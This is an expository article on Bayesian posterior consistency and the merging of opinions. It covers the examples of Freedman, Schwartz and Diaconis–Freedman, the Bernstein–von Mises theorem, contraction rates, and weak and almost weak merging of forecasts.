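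Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example in which the exceptional set is a single point. The parameter $\theta$ lies between 1 and 2, with a uniform prior. If $\theta$ is above 1, the observations are uniform between 0 and $2/\theta$, but if $\theta$ is exactly 1, they are uniform between 0 and 1. When $\theta = 1$, no observation exceeds 1, so the agent's posterior favours values of $\theta$ close to 2, for which the interval is barely longer than 1. The posterior mean is 1.83 after ten observations and tends to 2. The agent's forecasts still become accurate, because a parameter near 2 implies nearly the same distribution as $\theta = 1$. If the prior gave $\theta = 1$ any positive probability, the posterior would concentrate there instead.

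The exceptional set can also be uncountable. In another of Schwartz's examples, it contains the Cantor set, which has length zero but as many points as the real line.

### Finitely many dimensions

Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that if the observations take finitely many values, as with coins and dice, the posterior is consistent at exactly the parameter values in the prior's support.

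If a fraction $f$ of $n$ coin tosses land heads, the likelihood of a bias $p$, relative to that of a bias of $f$, is $e^{-nD(f\|p)}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a single toss. With 650 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood of 0.60 is about 200 times lower than that of 0.65. With 6,500 in 10,000, it is about $10^{23}$ times lower. The prior probability of a small interval around the truth may be tiny, but it is fixed, so it can't offset an exponentially growing likelihood ratio for long.

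*On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) removes the exceptional sequences as well. For a die with $k$ sides, it considers all agents whose priors give at least some minimum probability to every reasonable subset of the parameter values. Their posteriors concentrate near the observed frequencies at a common rate for every sequence, including Jeffreys's swinging series.

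According to Diaconis and Freedman, the support also determines consistency for other families with finitely many parameters, if they are smooth. Schwartz's uniform distributions aren't smooth, because the distribution jumps at $\theta = 1$.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

For smooth families, one can also describe the posterior's shape. Laplace found this result first, though it bears the names of Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises. The textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* proves a modern version. Suppose that $P_\theta$ varies smoothly with $\theta$, that some test can tell the true value $\theta_0$ from all values more than a fixed distance away, and that the prior has a density which is continuous and positive near $\theta_0$. Then

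$$d_{TV}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x^n),\; N\big(\hat\theta_n,\, \tfrac{1}{nI}\big)\Big) \to 0 \quad\text{in probability.}$$

The normal distribution on the right is centred on an efficient estimate $\hat\theta_n$, typically the value with the highest likelihood. The number $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of an observation changes as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_0$. For a coin with probability $p$ of heads, $\hat\theta_n$ is the observed frequency of heads and $I = 1/(p(1-p))$, so the normal distribution has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

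The prior doesn't appear in the limit because the posterior eventually concentrates on a region so narrow that the prior density is almost constant across it, and a constant factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The sceptic's prior density is proportional to $(1-p)^7$. Moving up from 0.65 by one posterior standard deviation lowers this prior density by 64% at a hundred tosses, by 9% at ten thousand and by 1% at a million.

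The optimist's posterior approaches the same normal distribution. By the triangle inequality, the total variation distance between the two agents' posteriors goes to zero, and so does the distance between their forecasts of the whole future. This result covers the coin with bias exactly 0.65, a case the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not settle. The convergence is in probability, so a large distance is improbable at any late time.

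The prior needs a density for the posterior to approach a normal distribution in total variation. An agent whose prior consists of a point mass on every rational number between 0 and 1 has a consistent posterior even if the coin's bias is $1/\sqrt2$. But that posterior always puts all its mass on a countable set, so its total variation distance from every normal distribution is 1.

### A prior that settles on the wrong answer

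Suppose a die has infinitely many sides and produces positive integers with unknown probabilities. The parameter is now the whole list of probabilities, and two lists are close if they give nearly the same probability to each of the first several integers. Freedman found that the result for ordinary dice fails here. In the example that Diaconis and Freedman recount, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so the integers 1, 2, 3 have probabilities 1/4, 3/16, 9/64 and so on. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior almost surely converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which the integer 1 has probability 3/4.

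Freedman's result is not limited to the value 3/4. Whenever the true distribution gives infinitely many integers positive probability, then for any wrong distribution, Freedman can construct a prior that makes the posterior converge to it.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes a simple recipe that Freedman used to construct such priors in a second paper in 1965. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the wrong answer and spreads the rest over distributions that each give probability zero to at least one integer.

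For example, let $G$ be the true distribution, $Q$ the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, and $G_k$ the distribution $G$ conditioned on values of at most $k$. The agent gives $Q$ probability 1/2 and divides the other half among the $G_k$ in proportion to $10^{-2^k}$. Since $G_k$ approaches $G$ as $k$ grows, every neighbourhood of $G$ has positive prior probability.

Suppose the largest of the first hundred observations is 17, a typical value. This rules out every $G_k$ with $k$ below 17. The remaining $G_k$ fit the data very well, but their combined prior probability is only about $10^{-131{,}000}$. $Q$ fits terribly. Each observation lowers its likelihood relative to the truth by a factor of 9 on average (geometric mean), so after a hundred observations the ratio is around $10^{-95}$. That is still far larger than $10^{-131{,}000}$, so the agent is almost certain of $Q$.

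More data make this worse, because the largest observation grows like $3.5 \log n$. The prior probability of the surviving $G_k$ therefore falls roughly like $10^{-n^{2.4}}$, faster than the relative likelihood of $Q$, which falls like $9^{-n}$.

This does not conflict with Doob's theorem, because the agent gave the exact distribution $G$ probability zero. Freedman attributes the failure to a prejudice about the tails. At any stage the agent has seen only finitely many of the integers, so its prior determines what it concludes about the rest.

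### Inconsistency is typical

Freedman's 1965 paper proves that unlucky matches of prior and truth are typical in a topological sense, even if building such a prior requires knowing the truth. Among all pairs of a true distribution and a prior, those for which the posterior is consistent form a *meagre* set, which means that countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set entirely. For example, the fractions are meagre among the numbers between 0 and 1.

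For a typical pair, the posterior doesn't settle on a wrong answer either. The expected posterior probability of any nonempty open set of distributions, however far from the truth, gets arbitrarily close to 1 at infinitely many times. Kleijn describes such posteriors as wandering aimlessly.

The proof starts from priors with finite support. One distribution in the support, $Q$, gives every integer positive probability, and each of the others excludes some integer. If the truth gives every integer positive probability, all the excluded integers eventually appear, and the agent becomes completely certain of $Q$. Such priors exist arbitrarily close to any prior in Prokhorov distance. Freedman then extends the failure from these priors to all pairs outside a meagre set.

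"Typical" in this sense differs from "probable", since a meagre set can have probability one. By Doob's theorem, each agent gives probability one to the set of distributions at which its own posterior is consistent, even if that set is meagre. Philosophers dispute which sense matters for rational belief.

### Tail-free priors

Freedman also found priors that are consistent at *every* distribution on the integers. The simplest comes from breaking a stick of length 1 into pieces, where the length of each piece is the probability of an integer. The piece for the integer 1 is a random fraction $S_1$ of the stick, the piece for 2 is a random fraction $S_2$ of what remains, and so on forever. If the fractions are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, the result is a *tail-free* prior.

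This works because $S_i$ is the probability that an observation equals $i$, given that it is at least $i$. Each observation of at least $i$ therefore acts as a toss of a coin with bias $S_i$. Because the fractions are independent in the prior, the agent learns about each coin separately, and the posterior for each one is consistent. For example, suppose that 25 of 100 observations are ones and 19 are twos. The posterior for $S_1$ is Beta(26, 76), with mean 0.25, and the posterior for $S_2$ is Beta(20, 57), with mean 0.26. Both means are close to the true value of 1/4.

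In the bad prior above, the fractions depend heavily on each other. The only distributions that give the integer 1 a probability near 1/4 have a largest possible value, so evidence about small integers changes the agent's beliefs about the tail.

An agent can keep definite opinions about the first thousand integers by giving their probabilities any joint prior and using independent random fractions only to divide the remaining probability among the later integers. Every prior therefore has a consistent prior arbitrarily close to it, as well as inconsistent ones. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates* (Fabius, 1964) extended most of Freedman's results to distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

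Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that a mixture of a tail-free prior and a point mass can be inconsistent. An agent with a consistent prior can therefore lose consistency by giving positive probability to one additional specific hypothesis. Such mixtures resemble the priors that Jeffreys proposed for testing hypotheses, so they are less contrived than Freedman's original examples.

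### The location problem

Bayesians had tended to reply to the 1963 example that nobody would use such a prior. In 1986 Diaconis and Freedman presented a failure with the kind of prior that a practising statistician had recommended. Their paper *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986) gives the technical proof.

An agent estimates the centre $\theta$ of a symmetric distribution from measurements $X_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, without knowing the distribution of the errors $\varepsilon_i$. It has a standard normal prior for $\theta$. For the error distribution it uses a *Dirichlet* prior, which extends the Beta prior from two outcomes to any number. An agent with a Dirichlet prior starts from a base distribution and forecasts with a weighted average of the base and the observed frequencies. Here the base is the Cauchy distribution, with density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$, and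 the agent makes the random error distribution symmetric by averaging it with its mirror image.

With a Dirichlet prior, an agent treats any value it hasn't seen before as a fresh draw from the base. If the true errors have a continuous density, no two measurements coincide, so every value is new. The agent's estimate then combines two parts. One is the estimate it would make if it knew that the errors were Cauchy, and the other is a weighted average of the midpoints between pairs of measurements. For some error distributions the first part dominates, and the posterior density of $\theta$ is then roughly proportional to

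$$\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{1+(X_i-\theta)^2} \approx e^{-nH(\theta)}, \qquad H(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\log\big[1+(X-\theta)^2\big].$$

The posterior concentrates wherever $H$ is smallest. Suppose that the true centre is 0 and that the errors are close to $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. Then

$$H(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\log\big[(1+a^2+\theta^2)^2 - 4a^2\theta^2\big].$$

The derivative of the expression in square brackets with respect to $\theta^2$ is $2(1+a^2+\theta^2) - 4a^2$, which is zero at $\theta^2 = a^2-1$. If $a > 1$, $H$ therefore has its minima at $\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$ and a local maximum at the true centre.

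For $a=2$, the minima of $H$ are at $\pm 1.73$, where $H$ is $\log 4$, compared with $\log 5$ at 0. After a hundred measurements, half on each side, the likelihood of 1.73 is about $(5/4)^{100}$, or five billion, times that of the true centre. The Cauchy distribution has a tall peak and very long tails, so treating half of the measurements as accurate and the other half as outliers gives a higher likelihood than treating all of them as off by 2.

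Each extra measurement near $+2$ multiplies the odds of $+1.73$ against $-1.73$ by $(2+\sqrt3)^2 \approx 13.9$, so with 51 measurements near $+2$ and 49 near $-2$, the odds are 194 to 1. As measurements accumulate, the agent's estimate switches between $1.73$ and $-1.73$ infinitely often. At most times the agent is nearly certain of one of these wrong answers.

In the full proof, the errors have a smooth density with three peaks, the highest at the centre. The mean and median of the measurements both converge to the true centre. The agent's estimate would also converge if the true error density rose steadily to a single peak and then fell. Using a normal base in the formula above removes the problem, since $H$ is then a parabola with its minimum at the true centre.

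Some critics objected that a Dirichlet prior gives probability one to discrete distributions, so the agent had ruled out a smooth error density from the start. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the density is in the prior's support, because every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. They add that a Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to any particular distribution, so once a distribution has caused trouble, one can always find a property that it lacks but that holds with prior probability one.

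They advise against using such priors mechanically in problems with many parameters, where arbitrary details of the prior can outweigh any amount of data. Diaconis and Freedman (1998) give a later example in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*. They estimate an unknown function of a long list of yes-or-no characteristics, using a prior that mixes models based on the first $k$ characteristics. The posterior is consistent for every function if the prior within each model is standard normal, but usually inconsistent if that prior is flat.

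### Schwartz's condition

Doob's theorem covers almost all parameter values without saying which. Schwartz gave a condition that one can check for a particular true distribution $P_0$.

> **Theorem (Schwartz, 1965).** Let $U$ be a neighbourhood of $P_0$. The posterior probability of $U$ tends to 1 $P_0$-almost surely if
>
> - for every $\delta > 0$, the prior gives positive probability to the set of candidates $P$ with $D(P_0\|P) < \delta$, and
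> - there is a sequence of tests of $P_0$ against the candidates outside $U$ whose error probabilities go to zero uniformly.

The proof writes the posterior probability of the candidates outside $U$ as a fraction:

$$\pi(U^c \mid x^n) = \frac{\int_{U^c} \frac{P(x^n)}{P_0(x^n)}\,\pi(dP)}{\int \frac{P(x^n)}{P_0(x^n)}\,\pi(dP)}.$$

The first condition keeps the denominator from shrinking too fast. For a candidate with divergence below $\delta$, the law of large numbers implies that the likelihood ratio $P(x^n)/P_0(x^n)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-n\delta}$. Because these candidates together have positive prior probability, the denominator eventually exceeds $e^{-n\delta}$ too.

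The tests make the numerator shrink faster. Applying a fairly reliable test to successive blocks of data and pooling the results gives a test whose error probabilities are at most about $e^{-rn}$ for some $r > 0$. Under $P_0$, this test almost surely accepts $P_0$ from some time on. On the samples where the test accepts $P_0$, the expected value of the numerator is at most the average probability that the test accepts $P_0$ when the data come from a candidate outside $U$. This probability is at most about $e^{-rn}$, so choosing $\delta$ smaller than $r$ makes the fraction go to zero.

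Kleijn notes that suitable tests always exist for neighbourhoods in the sense of weak convergence, because one can compare averages of bounded functions of the data with their expected values. The first condition is therefore enough for consistency in Prokhorov distance. *Both necessary and sufficient conditions for Bayesian exponential consistency* (2008) discusses the further conditions that stronger kinds of consistency require.

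Schwartz's example with the uniform distributions meets the first condition, because values of $\theta$ near 2 have positive prior probability and arbitrarily small divergence from the truth. It violates the second if $U$ contains only parameter values near 1, since no test can reliably distinguish the truth from values of $\theta$ arbitrarily close to 2. The failures in infinite dimensions violate the first condition instead. In the infinite die example, every $G_k$ gives zero probability to some values that can occur under the truth, so the divergence from the truth to $G_k$ is infinite. No candidate has a smaller divergence than $Q$, at $2\log 3 \approx 2.2$, even though the $G_k$ come arbitrarily close to the truth in total variation. In the location problem, the Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions, and the divergence from a continuous density to any of them is infinite.

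Even with a single parameter, a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee a small divergence. In a third example of Schwartz's, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1 if $\theta = 0$. If $\theta$ is slightly above 0, the density is nearly uniform except close to 0, and at a point $z$ between 0 and $\theta$ it is only $e^{-1/(z+\theta^2)}$. Under the uniform distribution, an observation falls in that stretch with probability $\theta$, and when it does, it lowers the log likelihood of $\theta$ by $1/(z+\theta^2)$. The divergence is the average reduction over all observations, about $\log(1/\theta)$, so it grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0, while the total variation distance goes to zero. If $\theta = 0$ is the truth, a uniform prior still gives a consistent posterior, because it puts enough probability on values of $\theta$ below half the smallest observation so far,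 and the data provide no evidence against those values. With a prior density that vanishes fast enough near 0, the posterior doesn't converge to 0.

So Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives another example, in which the observations fall in an interval of known length 1 and unknown position. Every other position rules out some observations that the true one allows, so its divergence from the truth is infinite and no prior satisfies the condition. The posterior is still consistent, because the smallest and largest observations soon locate the interval closely. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) looks for conditions better suited to finitely many parameters. It strengthens the requirement that different parameters give different distributions, and links the remaining failures to densities that oscillate in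 a peculiar way.

### How fast the posterior concentrates

A *contraction rate* is a sequence $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks to zero such that the posterior probability that the parameter is within $\varepsilon_n$ of its true value tends to 1. Rates usually leave out constant factors. With finitely many parameters and a smooth model, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$ for every prior with a positive continuous density. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) points out that in infinite dimensions the rate depends heavily on the prior.

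Schwartz's argument suggests how much prior probability is needed near the truth to get a rate of convergence. The neighbourhoods of the truth must now shrink as data arrive. Tests can separate the truth from candidates at distance $\varepsilon_n$ with errors of about $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$, so the prior probability near the truth must not be much smaller than these errors. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart made this the standard condition in 2000.

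For a single parameter, the prior probability within $\varepsilon$ of the truth is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$ gives a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, only slightly worse than the correct $1/\sqrt n$. In infinite dimensions, this probability can fall much faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If it falls like $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$, setting it equal to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$ gives $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$. Ten times the accuracy then takes a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times for a coin's bias.

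The standard condition also limits how much the log likelihood ratio can vary. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2013) derives a convergence rate for a simple family of heavy-tailed distributions for which no prior meets that condition. The proof instead assumes a lower bound on the prior probability of Schwartz's neighbourhoods and a mild integrability condition.

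Several recent papers work with Wasserstein distances. The $W_1$ distance between a posterior and a point mass at the truth is the posterior's average distance from the truth, so by Markov's inequality any bound on it gives a contraction rate. *Posterior contraction rates in Sobolev norms and Bayesian derivative estimation* (2026) uses this idea with the root mean square distance to obtain rates for families with infinitely many parameters, in norms strong enough to cover derivatives of the unknown function. *$L^2$ over Wasserstein* (2026) derives consistency in a Wasserstein distance from Schwartz's theorem.

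The choice of distance matters most when the agent wants to learn the structure behind a distribution. Suppose the data come from a mixture of several groups, and the parameter is the *mixing measure*, which gives each group's centre and size. Two different arrangements of groups can produce nearly the same density, so an agent can estimate the density well long before it has located the groups. *Convergence Rates for Latent Mixing Measures in Infinite Homoscedastic Location-Scale Mixture Models* (2026) therefore measures convergence by the Wasserstein distance between mixing measures, following work by XuanLong Nguyen in 2013. This distance is small only if nearly all the probability lies close to the true centres.

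## What can two agents still agree on when absolute continuity fails?

Suppose one agent has a uniform prior over a coin's bias, while another is certain that the bias is a ratio of two whole numbers. The second agent gives every such fraction strictly between 0 and 1 positive prior probability. Suppose the fractions with denominator $b$ in lowest terms have a combined probability of $1/(b(b-1))$, divided equally among them. Then 1/2 has probability 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 have 1/12 each, and 13/20, which is 0.65, has 1/3,040.

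The event "the long-run frequency of heads is a fraction" has probability 1 for the fraction agent and 0 for the uniform agent, so the two measures are mutually singular and the total variation distance between the agents' forecasts of the entire future always stays at 1. Diaconis and Freedman point out that two priors are mutually singular exactly when their predictive measures are, and that Dirichlet priors are usually mutually singular. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to mutually singular measures.

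Even so, both priors give positive probability to every interval of biases, so both posteriors concentrate on the true bias, whatever it is. In the figures below, 65% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Uniform agent's forecast | Fraction agent's forecast | Gap | Prokhorov distance between posteriors | Total variation, entire future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.653 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 1 |
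| 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6500 | 0.6503 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 1 |

The gap between the forecasts grows at first because the fraction agent favours the wrong fraction. After a thousand tosses it gives 2/3 a probability of about 0.89, since 2/3 started with 250 times the prior probability of 13/20 and fits 650 heads almost as well. The fraction 13/20 overtakes 2/3 after about 8,900 tosses. If the bias were $1/\sqrt 2$, the fraction agent would never settle on one fraction, but would move to closer and closer approximations with larger denominators.

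### Agreement about the near future

Kalai and Lehrer introduced weak merging to describe this kind of agreement. Two measures $P$ and $Q$ merge weakly if, for every fixed $k$,

$$\sup_A \big|P(A \mid x^n) - Q(A \mid x^n)\big| \to 0 \quad Q\text{-almost surely},$$

where $A$ ranges over the events that the next $k$ observations decide.

It is enough to check the next observation. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, credits this fact to Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky. To see why it is true, let $\delta_n$ be the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the next observation after $n$ observations. The distance over the next $k$ observations is at most the expected sum of the gaps along the way,

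$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\delta_n + \delta_{n+1} + \cdots + \delta_{n+k-1} \,\big|\, x^n\big].$$

If $\delta_n$ goes to zero, this sum does too, by the same lemma of Hunt's that completes the Blackwell–Dubins proof. The argument fails for the infinite future because the sum then has infinitely many terms and can stay large even as each term goes to zero.

The horizon $k$ has to stay fixed while the data accumulate. At any time, the distance between the uniform agent and the fraction agent tends to 1 as the horizon grows, so they always disagree almost completely about some long run of tosses. The Gaussian observations with means $c/\sqrt m$ behaved the same way.

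Diaconis and Freedman use a different definition, based on weak convergence. Two sequences of beliefs $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ merge weak-star if $R(\alpha_n, \beta_n) \to 0$ for every function $R$ that is continuous with respect to weak convergence and equals 0 when its arguments are equal. The Prokhorov distance is one such function. For coin tosses the two definitions are equivalent, because the Prokhorov distance between two forecasts of the whole sequence goes to zero exactly when their distance over every fixed horizon does.

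For observations on a continuous scale, weak-star merging is weaker than weak merging. Suppose that, after $n$ days, one agent is certain that tomorrow's temperature will be exactly 20 degrees and another is certain that it will be exactly $20 + 1/n$. Their forecasts merge weak-star, but the total variation distance between them is always 1, so they don't merge weakly.

If the observations can also be arbitrarily large, a vanishing Prokhorov distance doesn't guarantee weak-star merging. Diaconis and Freedman give the example of point masses at $n$ and $n + 1/n$, which are at Prokhorov distance $1/n$. Some bounded continuous function equals 1 at every whole number $n \ge 2$ and 0 at every corresponding $n + 1/n$, so the two forecasts' expected payoffs for a bet that pays this function differ by 1 for every $n \ge 2$.

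Terminology varies between authors. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, use "merging" for what Kalai and Lehrer call weak merging, and "weak merging" for an even weaker property that Lehrer and Smorodinsky call almost weak merging. They note that, with a fixed finite set of outcomes, Kalai and Lehrer's notion is the same as the weak-star merging that D'Aristotile, Diaconis and Freedman studied in 1988. The terms here follow Kalai and Lehrer, and Lehrer and Smorodinsky.

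### Consistency as agreement with everyone

The uniform agent's forecasts merge weakly with the fraction agent's, and would do so with those of any other agent watching the coin, because the uniform prior is consistent at every bias.

> **Theorem (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986).** Suppose the observations are independent given the parameter, different parameter values give different distributions, and the map from parameter values to distributions and its inverse are continuous. Then a prior $\pi$ is consistent at every parameter value if and only if, for every other prior $\rho$, the forecasts of two agents with priors $\pi$ and $\rho$ merge weak-star, almost surely under the second agent's measure.

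Suppose first that $\pi$ is consistent at every parameter value, meaning that the first agent's posterior converges to a point mass at the true $\theta$, whatever $\theta$ is. The second agent is then certain that this will happen. By Doob's theorem, the second agent is also certain that its own posterior will converge to a point mass at $\theta$, so it is certain that the two posteriors will approach the same limit.

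Continuity extends this from the parameter to the observations. An agent's expected payoff from a continuous bet on future observations is the posterior average of the expected payoff given $\theta$. If the expected payoff given $\theta$ varies continuously with $\theta$, and the posterior converges to the true value of $\theta$, the agent's expected payoff converges to the expected payoff under that true value.

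For the converse, suppose the second agent is certain of a value $\theta$, so its forecasts are always those of $P_\theta$. If the first agent's forecasts merge with them almost surely under $P_\theta$, they converge to $P_\theta$. The map's inverse is also continuous, so the first agent's posterior then converges to $\theta$. The same argument applies to every $\theta$, so $\pi$ is consistent everywhere.

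Unlike the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, this result assumes nothing about the second agent. For example, the sceptic, the fraction agent and someone certain that the bias is 0.65 are all sure that their forecasts will merge with the uniform agent's. But if they think the bias may be above 1/2, they can't be equally sure about an agent whose prior covers only biases below 1/2. Similarly, someone certain that the infinite die's true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4 will be sure that an agent with Freedman's inconsistent prior ends up forecasting the integer 1 with probability 3/4.

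Diaconis and Freedman present the theorem as a reason for subjectivists such as de Finetti and Savage to care about consistency. Subjectivists don't think there is a true parameter for the posterior to converge to, but they can still ask whether other people would expect to agree with them.

The continuity conditions are necessary. Suppose each coin has a label between 0 and 1. If the label is below 1/2, the coin's bias is half the label. If it is above 1/2, the bias is halfway between the label and 1. A coin labelled 1/2 is fair. For example, a coin labelled 0.4 has a bias of 0.2, and one labelled 0.8 has a bias of 0.9. An agent with a uniform prior over labels observes tosses of a fair coin. Its prior gives a fair coin probability zero, and the closest biases it considers possible are just under 1/4 and just over 3/4. Both have labels close to 1/2, so the posterior concentrates on the correct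 label. But the agent's forecast is near 1/4 or 3/4 at most times, so it doesn't converge to 1/2.

The theorem also depends on independence. Al-Najjar and Shmaya discuss an agent that watches a fair coin but treats the entire infinite sequence of tosses as the parameter. After $n$ tosses, its posterior is spread evenly over all sequences that begin with those tosses. The posterior is consistent because it converges weakly to a point mass on the true sequence, since sequences that share a long beginning count as close. But the agent forecasts heads with probability 1/2 forever, while someone who knew the parameter would know every future toss, so their forecasts don't merge at all.

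### How many environments can one agent learn to forecast?

Ryabko showed that an agent can merge strongly with coins of only countably many different biases, but an agent with a uniform prior over the bias merges weakly with a coin of any bias.

No agent can merge weakly with every environment. Leike gives the standard counterexample. For any agent, there is a deterministic environment in which each coin toss lands on the side the agent considered less likely, or on either side if the agent gave both probability 1/2. The side that comes up always has true probability 1, but the agent gave it at most 1/2, so its forecast is off by at least 1/2 on every toss.

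Noguchi found exactly which sets of environments an agent can learn to forecast in this sense. His theorem uses *conditioning rules*, each of which sorts all finite histories into finitely many classes. An environment follows a rule to within $\varepsilon$ if its probabilities for the next observation differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two histories in the same class. A coin with independent tosses follows the simplest rule, which puts all histories in one class. If the chance of heads is 1/3 after a head and 2/3 after a tail, the environment follows a rule with two classes, one for each result of the last toss.

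Noguchi proved that some agent merges weakly with every environment in a set if and only if a countable list of rules works for the whole set. This means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, each environment almost surely follows some rule on the list to within $\varepsilon$ from some time on. To prove that such a list is sufficient, he constructed an agent that forecasts with the observed frequencies in the current class and switches to finer rules as it collects more data.

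For example, a Markov chain of order $m$ is an environment in which the chances for the next toss depend only on the last $m$ tosses. There is one rule for each $m$, so the list of rules is countable, and a single agent can merge weakly with Markov chains of every order, even though there are uncountably many of these chains.

The learnable set is far larger than any set with which an agent can merge strongly, but *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* finds that, with probability one, two priors drawn at random have no chance of merging even weakly. Noguchi shows that the usual mathematical criteria for size give conflicting or unclear results for learnable sets, and leaves open whether they are large or small in general.

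### Allowing exceptional times

Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) introduced almost weak merging, which requires the forecasts of the near future to be close at all but a vanishing fraction of times. Equivalently, the average of the gaps $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n$ goes to zero almost surely.

Suppose a coin always lands heads. An agent is certain of heads on every toss except those numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives heads probability 1/2. Its forecast is wrong on seven of the first million tosses, so the average error is tiny. But these exceptional tosses never stop, so the agent merges with the truth almost weakly but not weakly.

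If $P$ is the agent's measure and $Q$ the truth, a sufficient condition for almost weak merging is that

$$\frac1n \log\frac{P(x^n)}{Q(x^n)} \to 0 \quad Q\text{-almost surely}.$$

In other words, the agent's probability for the history can become arbitrarily small compared with the true probability, as long as the ratio doesn't shrink exponentially. In the example, the ratio after a million tosses is $2^{-7}$. Schwartz's requirement on the prior probability near the truth guarantees that the ratio doesn't shrink exponentially, as the proof of Schwartz's theorem showed.

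Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove almost weak merging for stationary processes, in which the probability of a pattern doesn't depend on when it occurs. In one of their examples, an economy has a hidden state, good or bad, which persists from one period to the next with probability $p$. The agent sees only a noisy signal that matches the hidden state with probability $q$, and it knows neither $p$ nor $q$. Its posterior for $p$ and $q$ is consistent, but this doesn't obviously make its forecasts accurate, because the correct forecast is a complicated function of the entire history. Their theorem implies that the agent's forecasts merge almost weakly with those of someone who knows the long-run frequencies of all patterns. They also give a stationary process for which weak merging fails, so the "almost" can't be dropped.

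Merging is also connected to calibration, which compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 2012) relates different kinds of merging to different kinds of calibration. According to Al-Najjar and Shmaya, the result is that an agent merges almost weakly with the truth exactly when its forecasts pass all calibration tests of a certain type.

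### An error budget

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much error an agent accumulates along the way. Let $Q$ be the truth, and let $D_m$ be the divergence from the true forecast of the $m$-th observation to the agent's. If the agent gives the truth a prior weight $w$, the earlier bound of $\ln(1/w)$ on its total divergence limits the sum of these errors:

$$\sum_{m=1}^n \mathbb{E}_Q[D_m] \le \ln\frac1w \quad\text{for every } n.$$

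The fraction agent assigns a weight of 1/3,040 to a bias of 0.65, so its errors on that coin add up to at most 8.0 over infinitely many tosses.

The uniform agent gives every single bias a weight of zero, so its total error has no such bound and grows like about $\tfrac12\ln n$ over $n$ tosses. After $m$ tosses of a coin with bias $p$, its forecast is typically off by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. A small error $\delta$ in the forecast has a divergence of about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, so the expected divergence on the next toss is about $1/(2m)$, and summing this over the $n$ tosses gives the estimate.

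For a coin of bias 0.65, the total is close to $\tfrac12\ln n - 0.68$, which is 1.6 after a hundred tosses, 3.9 after ten thousand and 6.2 after a million. It passes 8.0, the bound for the fraction agent, only after about 36 million tosses. Until then, the agent that gave the truth probability zero has accumulated less expected error than this bound, even though the fraction agent gave the truth a positive probability.

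In a smooth model with $d$ parameters and a smooth prior, each parameter contributes about $1/(2m)$ at step $m$, so the total grows like $\tfrac d2\ln n$. A six-sided die has five free parameters, since its six probabilities add up to 1, so its total grows like $2.5\ln n$. The average error per observation is about $\tfrac{d}{2n}\ln n$, which goes to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared gap between the agent's forecasts and the true probabilities also goes to zero in expectation.

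A similar sum distinguishes strong merging from weak merging. Huttegger and colleagues state a special case of a theorem by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev for two measures on coin tosses that give every finite history positive probability. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if and only if the squared Hellinger distances between their successive forecasts of the next toss have a finite sum, $Q$-almost surely. This extends Kakutani's criterion to agents who learn from the data. Weak merging requires only that the distances go to zero. For the uniform agent and a coin of known bias, the squared distance after $m$ tosses is about $1/(4m)$ on average, which goes to zero too slowly for the sum to be finite.

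### Who needs which guarantee?

Kalai and Lehrer studied weak merging because people who discount the future don't need anything stronger. Suppose an agent's payoffs are between 0 and 1 in each period, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the agent's choices don't affect what it observes. Everything after the next 44 periods carries less than 1% of the total weight. If the agent's probabilities for events in those 44 periods are within 0.01 of the true ones, its estimate of the value of any plan is off by less than 0.02. This holds even if its beliefs about long-run frequencies are entirely wrong.

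Almost weak merging isn't enough for such an agent, because an exceptional time might be the one it cares about. In the earlier example, an agent about to bet on toss 1,000,000 gains nothing from having forecast the previous 899,999 tosses correctly.

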